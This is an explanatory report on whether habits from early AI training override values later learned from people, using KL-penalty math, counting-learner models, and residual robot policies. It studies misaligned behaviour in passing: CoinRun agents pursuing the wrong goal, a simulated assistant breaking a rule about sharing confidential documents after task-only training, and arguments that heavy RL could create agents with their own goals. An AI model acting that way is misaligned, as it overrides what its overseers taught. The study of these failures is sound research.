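# Whether what an AI learns first overrides the values it later learns from people

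## The question and the terms it needs

AI systems usually learn in stages. They gain most of their skills in a long first stage, from internet text or in a simulator. Much shorter later stages adjust how they behave, partly with examples, corrections and judgements from people. The first stage also leaves habits, some of which conflict with what people later try to teach. Whether the early habits or the later teaching determines what the system does matters in practice to anyone who builds robots or chatbots. It is also a central question in AI alignment, the field that works on making AI systems act as people intend.

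### A robot arm and three tests

Suppose engineers train a robot arm in simulation, over millions of attempts, to fetch cups as quickly as possible. A few people then spend an afternoon guiding the real arm, and they slow it down whenever someone's hand is close. Both stages have counterparts in published research. *π∗0.6* (2025), a report on a robot model that learns from its own experience, describes a scoring rule that subtracts one point for every step until the task is done. In the experiments of *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026), simulated users correct a robot that already knows its task, and some intervene because it moves faster than they allow.

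Someone now reaches across the counter while the arm is carrying a cup, and the quickest path passes a few centimetres from the person's hand. The demonstrations included this scene, and in them the arm slowed down. Speed and gentleness call for incompatible actions here. This is a *conflict test*, a situation that shows which behaviour appears when early and late training favour different actions.

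A *coverage test* looks at behaviour in situations that the later training did not include. For the arm, this could be a kitchen where nobody has demonstrated anything, with a low shelf, poor light and a hand in an oven glove. Roboticists also run such tests for ordinary performance. The experiments in *π0.5* (2025) all took place in settings absent from the robot's training, including three real homes. If the arm moved quickly past the gloved hand, the result would be ambiguous. The old habit of moving fast might still govern every scene that the demonstrations left out, or the arm's vision system might not have recognised the glove as a hand.

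Finally, the engineers return the arm, which by now slows down near hands, to the simulator for another month of speed training in scenes without people, so nothing rewards or penalises what it does near a hand. Checking whether it still slows down afterwards is a *persistence test*, which measures whether behaviour from one stage survives further training on something else. This sort of retraining is normal for robots. *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (2026), for instance, presents a robot that resumes training in the middle of a job whenever its simulated copy detects a change in the surroundings.

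If the arm rushes past hands after the extra month of training, that month may have taught it to rush. A better test would use training unrelated to speed, such as stacking boxes at a fixed pace. If the arm then rushed past hands again, the early habit would have returned without anyone training it, which researchers call reversion.

In this report, a learned preference is *shallow* if it holds where it was trained but fails the coverage test or the persistence test. An arm that rushes past the hand even in the demonstrated scene has hardly any preference for gentleness, so the term doesn't apply to it. *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) uses the word differently, to mean a preference for a superficial feature that happened to accompany the underlying value in the training data. An arm that had learned to slow down for bare skin would have this kind of preference. The preference would probably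 fail with the oven glove, but it might survive any amount of further training.

### How the stages work

A *policy* is the rule a system uses to choose its next action or word from what it observes. In modern systems, a neural network usually computes it. Lambert (2025) explains the idea with a thermostat in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training. The thermostat observes the room's temperature, switches the heater on or off, and receives a *reward*, a number that scores the result. The reward is 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first, the thermostat switches the heater at random. *Reinforcement learning* (RL) adjusts the policy over many attempts so that actions that lead to more reward become more likely.

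The arm's first stage works the same way. Under the rule in *π∗0.6*, the arm loses one point for each step before success, nothing for the successful last step, and a large number of points for failure. A direct run of 100 steps scores about −100, and a careful one of 150 steps about −150. The score includes nothing about the hand, so gentleness only lowers it by 50 points.

For the afternoon of demonstrations, the engineers use *imitation learning*, which needs no reward. They record what a person made the arm do in each situation and train the network to reproduce it. In situations outside the recordings, the network's behaviour depends on how it generalises.

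Language models are trained in several stages. In the first and largest, *pretraining*, a network learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. The result is a *base model*, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In Lambert's example, a base model given a question about the capital of France continues with more questions about capitals.

Many developers then add *midtraining*, a stage of training on selected documents. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it to mean an intermediate phase, shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning, that mixes specialised material such as code and mathematics with general text. Midtraining for the open model *Olmo 3* (2025) used 100 billion tokens, the word pieces developers use to measure text.

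*Post-training* covers everything that turns the base model into an assistant. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) is imitation learning on example responses. *Preference optimization* trains the model using judgements, made by people or other models, of which of two responses is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second network to predict those judgements and use its score as the reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on the judgements, without a second network. Robot builders have adopted much of this sequence. According to *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), many robot models now start with web pretraining, continue with SFT on demonstrations by people steering the robot remotely, and sometimes finish with a further post-training stage.

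The contrast between "first" and "from people" is less clear for language models than for the arm. People wrote most of the text that a base model learns from, so its early habits come from people too. And a good deal of post-training is RL on mathematics and code, where a program checks the answers and human preferences play no part. For this question, a *human-derived preference* has a narrower meaning: a tendency learned from demonstrations, corrections or comparisons. A model can learn such a preference after a huge pretraining stage and before a large stage of RL.

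Engineers have ways to limit how much a later stage changes. One relies on the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a new distribution P and an old one Q it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) ),

where the sum runs over the possible actions x. Suppose that near a hand the arm's base policy passes fast with probability 0.9 and slowly with probability 0.1. Moving to an even split gives 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. Reversing the habit altogether, to 0.1 fast and 0.9 slow, gives about 1.76.

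Lambert explains that developers using RLHF commonly subtract this quantity, multiplied by a constant β, from the reward. If people award 1 for a slow pass and 0 for a fast one, and β is 0.5, the even split scores highest at 0.24, against 0.10 for the unchanged policy and 0.02 for the reversed habit. If β is 0.1, the reversed habit scores highest at 0.72, against 0.45 for the even split. So an early habit can survive a conflict test because the engineers' formula penalizes moving away from it, even when people have clearly stated what they want.

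The other common safeguard is *replay*, which mixes earlier training data into later training. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a very small model on four tasks in turn: addition, reversing digits, sorting digits and addition modulo 1000. Its accuracy on the old tasks collapsed as it learned each new one. When the model also trained on old-task examples it had generated, the forgetting disappeared. But replay does not separate the useful parts of earlier training from the rest. If engineers replay the arm's simulator runs to keep its grip steady, they will also reinforce the speed it learned there.

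### Skills do not compete with values

A *capability* is what a system is able to do. A *value* is a stable tendency that determines which action it takes when its aims conflict. A system can have a value in this sense without having feelings or convictions. For example, a robot arm has a value if it reliably takes longer to finish a task in order to avoid people's hands.

The arm needs to grip whether it moves fast or slowly, so the skill of gripping doesn't conflict with gentleness. The conflict comes from habits and aims the arm picked up along with the skill, such as accelerating whenever the path is clear or trying to finish in few steps. Some robot designs depend on this separation between a skill and what was learned with it. For example, a *residual policy* adds a learned correction to the output of a base policy that usually stays frozen.

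An experiment with a video game shows that an AI can act skilfully while pursuing the wrong aim. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents still dodged the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. Running right had earned the same reward as fetching the coin, and it was apparently easier to learn. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Those levels were part of training from the start, so the result is evidence about which situations training needs to include, and offers little evidence about whether early or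 late training has more influence. But it does suggest that a small amount of data can redirect an aim if it includes cases where the two aims require different actions.

An AI can fail a test because it lacks a skill rather than because it has lost a value. To pass a hand gently, an arm must detect hands and move smoothly at low speed, and an arm that cannot do these things will fail all three tests whatever its values. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) defines a system as pursuing the wrong goal only if it was capable of achieving the intended one in that setting. Any experiment on competing stages should also check that the system had the capabilities it needed.

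Whether what an AI learns first overrides the values it later learns from people therefore has no single answer. Much of what a system learns first is skill, which doesn't override any values. For the rest, the three tests can give different results on the same arm. It might slow down at the familiar counter but rush in the new kitchen, or slow down in both but lose the habit after a month in the simulator. Saying that the early training overrode the later values would be false at the familiar counter, possibly true in the new kitchen, and misleading after the simulator, where the newest training may have caused the loss. These failures have different causes and would need different repairs: a smaller β, more varied demonstrations, or replay of the demonstrations during later training.

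### Two opposed expectations

Many researchers expect early training to dominate, and the simplest reason is that it is so much larger than later training. By Lambert's figures, pretraining the model underneath DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, took 2.8 million hours of processor time, while R1's reinforcement learning (RL) took 147,000. The argument is that such a small adjustment can select among things the network already contains but cannot build much that is new. The best-known version is the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, from a 2023 paper on a model called LIMA. It holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which format to use with users. Lambert thinks this is wrong as a general account, because RL on mathematics problems can raise a base model's scores on a wide range of reasoning tests.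 In any case, the hypothesis is about knowledge and style. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), which tries to make it precise, also measures performance on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and instruction following, which differ in kind from the arm's dilemma.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply the idea to character in *The Persona Selection Model*. They think a base model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They expect post-training to reuse what the model has already learned because that is an easier way to fit the new data, much as evolution adapted one forelimb into arms, wings and flippers.

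Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues found in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that game-playing agents tend to rely on their early experience and ignore useful evidence that comes later. This is weaker evidence than it seems that early learning overrides later values. According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), more recent work explains such failures by measurable damage to the network, such as units that have stopped responding. A network with this damage learns anything new badly, which is different from holding on to an old aim.

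The opposite expectation, that later training overrides earlier training, comes from how networks learn. Each training step adjusts the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) using only the current data. After pretraining, the original corpus affects the network only through the weights it left behind, and later adjustments can overwrite those. This is called *catastrophic forgetting*. Researchers have studied it since 1989, and *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) attributes it to new updates interfering with the way weights encode earlier knowledge. If forgetting is the main effect, the most recent training would prevail however much data came before it. Gentleness learned from demonstrations would then prevail the day after, but further training could erase it within a month.

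Some researchers expect either outcome, depending on the amount of later training. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), argues that relatively small amounts of RL bring out a character already present in the base model, while enough RL on long, real-world tasks would probably create an agent with its own goals. He thought that models were still largely in the first situation. Marks and colleagues also expect that massively larger post-training could weaken pretraining's influence, though they had not noticed this as post-training grew during 2025. The forum essay *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* assumes that RL uses at least as much computation as pretraining, and warns that the character chosen during fine-tuning may not be stable under it. Lambert's figure for DeepSeek R1 is far lower, at roughly 5%, but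 he also reports that the share is growing fast.

The evidence on these expectations comes from mathematical models of learning in stages, robots that learn first in simulation and then from people, and studies of what language models forget and what they return to. Other researchers have introduced values at chosen points in a language model's training, or tracked values across the training stages of released models.

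## What theory predicts when two training stages disagree

Two mathematical models predict exactly what happens when two training stages disagree. In the first, engineers penalize a system for moving away from its base policy, and the outcome depends on how strong the old habit is and how large the penalty is. In the second, a system counts what its surroundings have rewarded, and the outcome depends on how long each stage lasted and how much of the record survives. Neither model gives the first stage extra weight for coming first, so where early habits win, something other than the order of training must be responsible.

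### What a KL penalty does to an old habit

The best policy under RLHF's usual KL penalty can be worked out exactly. For a single situation, let π₀(y) be the base policy's probability of action y, π(y) the new policy's probability and r(y) the reward. The quantity to maximize is

Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

where the probabilities π(y) must add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short solution. Raising π(y) slightly changes the total at a rate of r(y) − β · (ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1). At the best policy this rate is the same for every action, because otherwise the total would rise if some probability moved from an action with a low rate to one with a high rate. So ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) equals r(y)/β plus a constant, and the best policy is

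π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z,

where Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. A second proof, in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), shows that this policy is the only solution. The objective equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*, so it is largest when the two are identical.

With two actions, it is easier to work with odds. The odds of the preferred action are its base odds multiplied by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in reward. In the earlier robot arm example, the reward difference is 1 and β is 0.5, so the odds rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. This raises the probability that the arm passes slowly from 10% to 45%.

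Now suppose the old habit is stronger, and the base policy passes slowly only one time in a hundred. Training raises the odds of a slow pass from 1/99 to about 0.075, a probability of about 0.07. Even after perfect training, the arm rushes past the hand 93 times in 100. For an even chance, Δr/β has to equal ln 99, about 4.6, so β would have to fall to about 0.22. For a 99% chance, Δr/β has to be twice as large, so β would have to fall to about 0.11.

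*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the base policy in the formula as a prior belief and the reward as evidence, with β setting how much the evidence counts.

If the base policy gives an action zero probability, no reward can introduce it, because zero times any exponential is still zero. Neural networks normally give every action some tiny probability, so the reward difference needed is large but finite. Raising a one-in-a-million action to an even chance takes a Δr/β of about 13.8. In practice, the system must also try an action before RL can reinforce it, and a one-in-a-million action has roughly a 90% chance of never appearing in 100,000 attempts. Demonstrations avoid this problem, since a person can show the arm a movement it would never have tried.

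Most tasks involve many decisions, so small habits compound. *Agentic Monte Carlo* applies the formula to whole sequences of actions, while *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a step-by-step version in which the long-run value of an action replaces its immediate reward. Suppose the arm makes 50 decisions while passing a hand and chooses the slow option with probability 0.9 each time. It completes the whole pass slowly only about 0.5% of the time. A base policy that looks mostly gentle at each step can therefore still be hard to correct. If people reward only a pass that is slow throughout, raising the probability of such a pass to one half requires a Δr/β of about 5.3, more than in the one-in-a-hundred case.

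### The order of the stages can drop out

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the same formula gives the optimum whether the reward comes from human preferences or from a program that checks answers. The effects of two training stages can therefore add up. Suppose an arm starts with even odds of passing slowly, human feedback adds 4 to the log odds, and speed training then subtracts 2. If each stage penalizes departures from the policy it started with, the arm ends up passing slowly 88% of the time, whichever stage comes first.

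If the speed training instead penalizes departures from the original base policy, the human feedback has no effect on the optimum, and the arm passes slowly 12% of the time. Engineers can settle which stage prevails by choosing which earlier policy to stay close to, perhaps without thinking of it as a choice about values.

The formula also implies that, in the persistence test, the optimal policy near a hand doesn't change if further training gives both actions the same reward there and the penalty is measured from the policy that already slows down. Any forgetting would then have to come from how the network is trained rather than from the objective. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* notes that practical algorithms optimize only approximations of this objective. A real network may stop well short of the optimum, or change its behaviour in one situation while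 training on another.

The formula is much less informative for the coverage test. It takes the reward in each situation as given, but in a kitchen where nobody has given demonstrations, the reward comes from a network's prediction of what people would have preferred. If that network fails to recognize a hand in an oven glove, it will probably score both passes alike, and the trained policy will keep the base policy's habit.

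### Adding a reward to an unknown one

The KL penalty keeps a policy near its old behaviour, but that behaviour is only a proxy for the policy's original objective. In *Residual Q-Learning* (2023), Li, Tang and colleagues tried to combine the old and new objectives directly. They start with a trained policy whose original reward is unknown, often because it learned by imitation, and look for the best policy for a weighted sum of that reward and a new one.

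This is possible because the old policy is assumed to come from maximum-entropy RL, which also rewards a policy for varying its actions. Under that assumption, the probability of an action grows exponentially with its long-run value, or Q-value. The log-probability therefore gives the Q-value, up to a constant that is the same for all actions in that situation. Li and colleagues define a residual Q-value as the new policy's Q-value minus the old policy's weighted Q-value. In the rule for learning this residual, the constants and the unknown reward cancel, leaving the new reward and the old policy's log-probabilities.

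For a single decision, the resulting policy has the form

π_new(y) ∝ π₀(y)^w · exp( r(y)/β ),

where w is the weight on the old aim and β now controls how random the new policy is. With w equal to 1 this is the KL formula again. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Policy Gradient*, also interpret the KL penalty as a reward. With w at 0.5, the arm that passed slowly one time in a hundred reaches 43% instead of 7% for the same human reward. So the balance between early and late aims becomes a number that engineers can set.

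Li and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks. In a highway simulation, the old policy drove safely and efficiently in any lane, and the new reward was for driving in the rightmost lane. On a scale from 0 for the left lane to 1 for the right, the car's average position moved from 0.46 to 0.97, while its success rate stayed at 97%. In a parking task, the car kept off the lines of the parking space in 96% of attempts, up from 58%, and still parked successfully in 99%.

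The old policy's quality limited what the method could do. When Li and colleagues started from an imitation policy that parked successfully only 71% of the time, the adjusted version kept off the lines in 66% of attempts. They warn that the adjusted policy may reach situations the old policy never learned to handle, where the old policy's probabilities are a poor guide to the original aim. In one task, the old behaviour largely survived. A car climbing a hill used an undesirable type of action 42 times per attempt before the adjustment and 38 times after, compared with 28 for a policy trained on both rewards together. Li and colleagues attribute such gaps mainly to approximation errors in the networks.

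In the parking task, they also tried two fine-tuning methods that use KL penalties. One performed much worse than residual Q-learning, and the other failed to find a policy that parked well. Their explanation is that a policy can be close to the old one in probability without achieving what the old one achieved. For example, one wrong turn of the wheel at the end is a small change in probability, but it ruins the parking.

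These results are weak evidence about conflicts of value. The new rewards were mostly unrelated to the old ones, so an agent could usually satisfy both. The researchers also wrote the new rewards by hand. Later methods use human input. *MEReQ* (2024) infers the added reward from human interventions, and *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) treats each emergency stop as a penalty.

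### A learner that counts

In the KL model, repeating the same feedback a thousand times doesn't move the optimum. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, study a learner for which the amount of experience is decisive. Their example is an assistant asked to share a document. It can complete the task by sending the document or follow a rule of conduct by withholding it.

Suppose many copies of the assistant face the same request at once. In each generation, either sending or withholding earns the reward for every copy, and only the copies that chose the rewarded action reproduce. Sending is rewarded in 80% of generations, but a population that always sends dies out the first time withholding is rewarded. If a share f of the copies sends, long-run growth depends on 0.8 · ln f + 0.2 · ln(1 − f), which is highest at f = 0.8. The population therefore grows fastest when the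 share that sends matches how often sending is rewarded, even though a single copy would do better by always sending.

The assistant doesn't know this frequency, so it keeps count. It starts with α imaginary observations in favour of the task and β in favour of conduct (this β has nothing to do with the KL penalty). Consider a document that people never want shared. After n_H experiences with people and then n in a sandbox, a training environment that rewards only finished tasks, the probability of sending it is

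(α + n) / (α + β + n_H + n).

With α and β both at 1, a hundred human experiences bring this down to about 1%, and a hundred sandbox experiences bring it back to 50%. Brennan and colleagues compare this learner with one that has a finite memory. After each experience, the second learner moves its probability a fixed fraction λ of the way towards whatever has just earned the reward:

new f = (1 − λ) · old f + λ · (1 if the task earned the reward, otherwise 0).

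| Memory | Human experiences first | Sandbox experiences until at least half the copies break the rule | Sandbox experiences until a first violation is likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts everything | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Counts everything | 100 | 100 | 12 |
| Counts everything | 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |
| Finite, λ = 0.1 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Finite, λ = 0.1 | Unlimited | 7 | 5 |

The last column assumes that an evaluator checks one copy after each sandbox experience. First violations come early because small risks accumulate. After n sandbox experiences, the risk at each check is roughly n/n_H, so the total risk grows roughly with the square of n, and a first violation becomes more likely than not after about √(2 · n_H · ln 2) experiences. A hundred times more human experience delays the first violation less than tenfold. If the evaluator checks 100 copies at once, even the assistant with 1,000 human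 experiences will probably break the rule within four sandbox experiences.

Human experience soon stops helping the finite-memory learner. Each sandbox experience removes a tenth of the remaining distance to always sending, however much human training came before. After seven sandbox experiences, less than half of the original distance is left.

### When the task comes first

The usual order in AI development is the reverse, with task training first and people second. After n sandbox experiences followed by m human ones, the counting learner sends the forbidden document with probability

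(α + n) / (α + β + n + m).

With α and β at 1, a single sandbox experience raises this to 0.67, and a hundred raise it to 0.99. A hundred experiences with people after that bring it back to 0.5. So the two orders are symmetrical if we judge by what most copies do.

The two stages look less symmetrical if the aim is to make violations rare. After a hundred sandbox experiences, it takes about 900 human ones to reduce the probability of a violation to 10%, and about 10,000 to reduce it to 1%. A short human stage after a long task stage would therefore leave the old habit mostly in place. This is the best theoretical support for the view that early training overrides later training because there is more of it. But only experience of the same dilemma counts, so a trillion words of text on other subjects would add nothing to the total for confidential documents.

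Forgetting helps a learner replace what it learned in the sandbox with what people teach it later. A finite-memory learner with λ = 0.1 that begins by always sending will send less than half the time after seven human experiences and less than 1% of the time after 44, however long the sandbox stage lasted. The same forgetting would let a later sandbox stage undo the lesson just as quickly. Brennan and colleagues add that favouring recent experience also helps when people's judgements change, since a learner that weights all its experience equally is slow to follow them.

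Designers can also make an early stage decisive on purpose. If they give the counting learner 10,000 imaginary observations in favour of conduct, then after 100 human experiences it takes about 10,100 sandbox experiences to reverse it, and the first violation becomes likely only after 119 sandbox experiences. An infinitely strong prior is an absolute prohibition, much like an action with zero probability in the KL model. A strong prior is dangerous if the designers are wrong. If people want the document shared 5% of the time, a deployment of 100 copies with the strong prior has a 0.1% chance of surviving 139 such requests, compared with 92% for the learner without that prior.

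### Small networks with and without replay

Real systems don't keep explicit counts, so Brennan and colleagues trained small neural networks in 144 artificial situations. Each situation consisted of two numbers, one for the stakes in the task and one for the stakes in the rule. In 60 of the situations, people never rewarded the task. Some networks learned to predict which action would earn the reward, and others used REINFORCE, a basic RL method. Each type trained for the same number of steps, either on the newest observation alone or with full replay, which drew on its whole history.

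In the first experiment, the learners had about 139 human experiences per situation, followed by 21 in the sandbox. Afterward, the prediction network with full replay broke the rule 12% of the time, close to the counting learner's 13%. Without replay, the prediction networks broke it more than 97% of the time after 3.5 sandbox experiences per situation. They reversed after one sandbox experience per situation, whether they had started with 14, 139 or 1,389 human experiences per situation. With replay, reversal took 15, 129 and 1,197 sandbox experiences per situation, respectively.

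In the second experiment, the learners had about 14 experiences per situation in the sandbox, then 139 with people. At the end, the prediction network with replay and the counting learner both still broke the rule about 10% of the time. The rate for the network without replay fell below 10% within about 30 generations. Replay preserved the unwanted lesson as effectively as it had preserved the wanted one in the first experiment.

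The training target sets the behaviour a network moves towards, and its memory of earlier training determines whether later training can change that. A prediction network minimizes its error by matching the true frequency, so if people reward the task 80% of the time, it moves towards choosing the task 80% of the time. A REINFORCE network maximizes its expected reward, which is highest if it always chooses the more frequently rewarded action, so it moves towards 100%. With full replay, the REINFORCE network followed the rule with near certainty both before and after the sandbox, because its stored history still favoured following the rule. Without replay, it was breaking the rule every time after ten sandbox experiences per situation.

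Brennan and colleagues also tested coverage by raising the stakes of the task to twice the highest level in training. The prediction networks broke the rule in 8% to 9% of cases on average. The REINFORCE networks broke it 83% of the time, even though they had followed it with certainty throughout the training range, and replay only reduced this to 69%. Adding an input that marked the situations where the rule applied made a prediction network do worse, breaking the rule 43% of the time.

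### How far the assumptions reach

The counting learner keeps a separate record for each situation. A month of stacking boxes would not change its record for hands, so the model cannot produce the reversion that a theorem about the "elasticity" of language models predicts. Networks share their weights across situations, so a lesson and its opposite can spread equally quickly. In the second experiment, the network without replay changed its behaviour after thirty generations spread over 144 situations, before most of those situations had come up again.

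The arithmetic of reversal needs only the counting rule, but the argument that matching frequencies is best also depends on unsuccessful copies leaving no descendants. If copies that break the rule keep 10% of their offspring, the best share for the task rises from 80% to 89%, and if they keep 20%, it is best to choose the task every time. If instead copies that refuse a rewarded task keep half their offspring, the best policy is to always follow the rule until the evidence favours the task. A learner with 1,000 human experiences would then first break the rule after more than 1,000 sandbox experiences, instead of about 37. The early violations in the table result from matching frequencies, and a system that acts on its best estimate would not show them.

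Selection must also affect all copies at once. When each copy serves a different user who judges independently, the best policy is again to choose whatever people reward most often. Chatbots probably face both kinds of selection, from company-wide rules and from millions of separate users.

The networks had two hidden layers of 32 units and received the stakes as clean numbers. A language model has to work out from a conversation whether a rule applies, and it starts with habits from an enormous corpus that its developers can replay only in part. The effect of replay at that scale has to be measured. Brennan and colleagues did not test a language model, but they propose training an open one in both orders, with and without replay, and comparing supervised learning with RL. They would also add a KL penalty to keep the model near its human-trained policy, and they expect a stronger penalty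 to make the human training harder to undo.

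## Robots that add human corrections to a fixed earlier policy

Both mathematical models treat early and late training as influences on a single policy. In *residual policy learning*, robot builders instead freeze the first policy and train a second, smaller network to correct its output. Later training cannot erase the first policy but may still override it, depending on when the second network can adjust the output and by how much. In most experiments so far, human corrections greatly improved the robot's skill at a task it was already attempting. This is probably easier than changing the robot's goal.

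### Adding two actions together

At each step, the frozen base policy observes the scene and proposes an action. The residual policy observes the scene too, often along with the proposed action, and outputs a correction. The robot executes the sum:

executed action = base action + residual.

Suppose the robot arm's speed ranges from +1 (full speed towards a person's hand) to −1 (full speed away from it). The base policy proposes +0.8. A person takes over and backs the arm away slowly, at −0.2. The residual network's training target is the difference, −0.2 − 0.8 = −1.0. Training changes only the residual network's weights.

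Engineers often set the last layer of the residual network to zero before training, so the robot starts out behaving exactly as the base policy does. *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) tested leaving this step out, and the robot took 16 minutes instead of 8 to learn to insert a peg.

Two groups, one led by Tom Silver and the other by Tobias Johannink, proposed the method independently in 2018. Their base policies were conventional controllers that engineers had designed by hand, and reinforcement learning supplied the corrections. Alakuijala, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Residual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, replaced the hand-designed controller with a network trained on demonstrations. They kept that network fixed partly to reduce the risk of catastrophic forgetting. In simulation, their robots coped better with unfamiliar conditions than robots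 whose whole policy they had fine-tuned with RL. (Residual Q-learning, despite its name, combines the values of actions rather than adding the actions themselves.)

### A bound can make the early habit unbeatable

In *Policy Decorator* (2024), Yuan, Mu and colleagues restrict each component of the residual to a range from −α to α. If α is 0.3, the closest the arm can get to the person's −0.2 is 0.8 − 0.3 = +0.5, so it still approaches the hand at half speed, however many corrections it receives. Without a bound, the residual can reach the −1.0 needed to change the base action from 0.8 to −0.2.

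This limit is stricter than a KL penalty, which a large enough reward can normally overcome. Under a bound, people can reverse the base policy's mild actions but not its most forceful ones. The same α of 0.3 would let them turn a base action of +0.2 into a slight retreat, at −0.1.

Yuan and colleagues had good reasons to bound the size of the corrections. Their residual learned from a reward for completing the task, with no person involved, and a robot that tries large random corrections during delicate work almost never succeeds, so it rarely gets a reward to learn from. They also argue that imitation policies often fail because small errors accumulate, and that slight adjustments can bring the robot back on course. In a cube-stacking task, bounds from 0.03 to 0.1 gave similar final success rates. A tight bound therefore suits a robot that nearly has the skill it needs, but would be a poor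 choice for an arm that has to do the opposite of what it learned.

Res-HIL uses a softer limit. Its training objective penalizes large residuals with a weight of 0.005 and rewards agreement with the person with a weight of 0.4. With only these two terms, the residual would settle at 0.4/0.405, or about 99%, of the person's correction, and the arm would retreat at −0.19. People could then overrule the base policy almost completely.

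Some systems also have a *gate*, which switches the residual on or off. When the gate is closed, the robot executes the base action unchanged.

### What freezing protects, and what it doesn't

Freezing the base policy preserves its behavior wherever the residual network adds no correction. Engineers can restore the original policy by removing that network. They also don't need the original training data, which the makers of a model may not have released.

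The correction also leaves the base policy unchanged. If an arm backs away from hands because a residual of −1.0 is added to a base proposal of +0.8, it will move at +0.8 whenever the correction is missing. The correction is right only for the base policy it was trained on. If engineers later retrained the base in simulation and its proposal rose to +1.0, the same residual would stop the arm instead of making it retreat.

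Some residual networks also depend on the base policy's image encoder. The one in *Compliant Residual DAgger* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) takes features from this encoder, which is frozen, as input. If such an encoder had never learned to distinguish an oven glove from a folded towel, the residual network might be unable to treat them differently, however clearly people demonstrated the difference.

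Freezing the base policy also doesn't protect the corrections from later training. Xu and colleagues trained one residual network once, on 50 episodes with human corrections, and it flipped books upright on a shelf in every test. They trained another on 20 episodes, then updated it after each of three further batches of ten. It became unstable, the person had to make larger and larger corrections, and the final version failed every test. Xu and colleagues connect this with catastrophic forgetting. The experiment comes close to testing whether early learning persists through later training, but the later training was on the same task and its data came from a robot whose behaviour had already changed.

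### Four experiments with people

*TRANSIC* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) resembles the robot arm example most closely, because its arm learned first in simulation and then from a person. In simulation, the arm learned four steps of assembling a small table. The real arm often failed because real cameras, motors and friction differ from simulated ones. An operator watched it, took over with a handheld controller when it went wrong, and then handed back control.

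The operator made 62 corrections while the arm pushed the tabletop into place, 434 while it grasped a table leg, 489 while it inserted the leg and 58 while it screwed the leg in. With a residual trained on these corrections, success over 20 trials rose from 35% to 100% for pushing, from 60% to 95% for grasping and from 35% to 85% for screwing. For insertion, it rose to 45%, but the paper gives both 15% and 5% as the starting rate.

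Without the gate, the robot succeeded at screwing 55% of the time instead of 85%. The operator had intervened in only about a fifth of the steps, so if the network had been trained on every step, most of its targets would have been zero. Jiang and colleagues think it would then have learned to correct too little.

In Compliant Residual DAgger, a person corrects the robot by pushing a handle on its arm while the base policy keeps running, so they can feel what the robot is about to do. (DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, means running a policy, collecting corrections where it fails and training on the enlarged dataset.) Xu and colleagues trained each base policy on 150 demonstrations and collected 50 correction episodes per task. Success rose from 40% to 100% at flipping books and from 20% to 70% at fitting a belt around two pulleys, again over 20 trials. Part of this gain came from force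 readings, which the residual network received and the base policy did not. The best method without force readings scored 45 percentage points lower on the books and 20 lower on the belt.

Res-HIL combines corrections with reinforcement learning. The base policy learns from 20 demonstrations. The robot then practises while a person watches and takes over whenever it seems about to fail. The residual network learns to match the person's actions, and training also slightly lowers the reward for the three steps before an intervention. Iavorskaia and colleagues allowed 20 minutes of practice for an easy peg insertion and 45 minutes for each of four harder tasks. They report the share of time under human control rather than the number of corrections. Final success rates ranged from 88% to 100%, compared with 28% to 70% for the base policies. Imitating the person was the most important component.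 Without it, the robot succeeded only 20% of the time on the easy peg insertion, even with the reward and the person's interventions.

Singh, Caniot and colleagues (2026), in *When, Where, and What to Correct*, found nearly the reverse. Their method, Adaptive Residual Correction, uses only 8 to 10 corrected attempts per task. The corrections train a gate that predicts when a person would be about to step in, and they show which combinations of joint movements people use. Within those limits, the robot learns the correction itself from a reward for success. Over 12 trials per task, a humanoid robot improved from 7 successes to 12 at stacking trays, from 3 to 7 at inserting a marker into a groove and from 2 to 8 at stacking cups. A residual that only imitated the person's corrections succeeded 3, 5 and 3 times, no better overall than the base policy. With so few trials the individual figures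 are rough, but the overall gap between the full method's 27 successes in 36 trials and the imitating residual's 11 is large.

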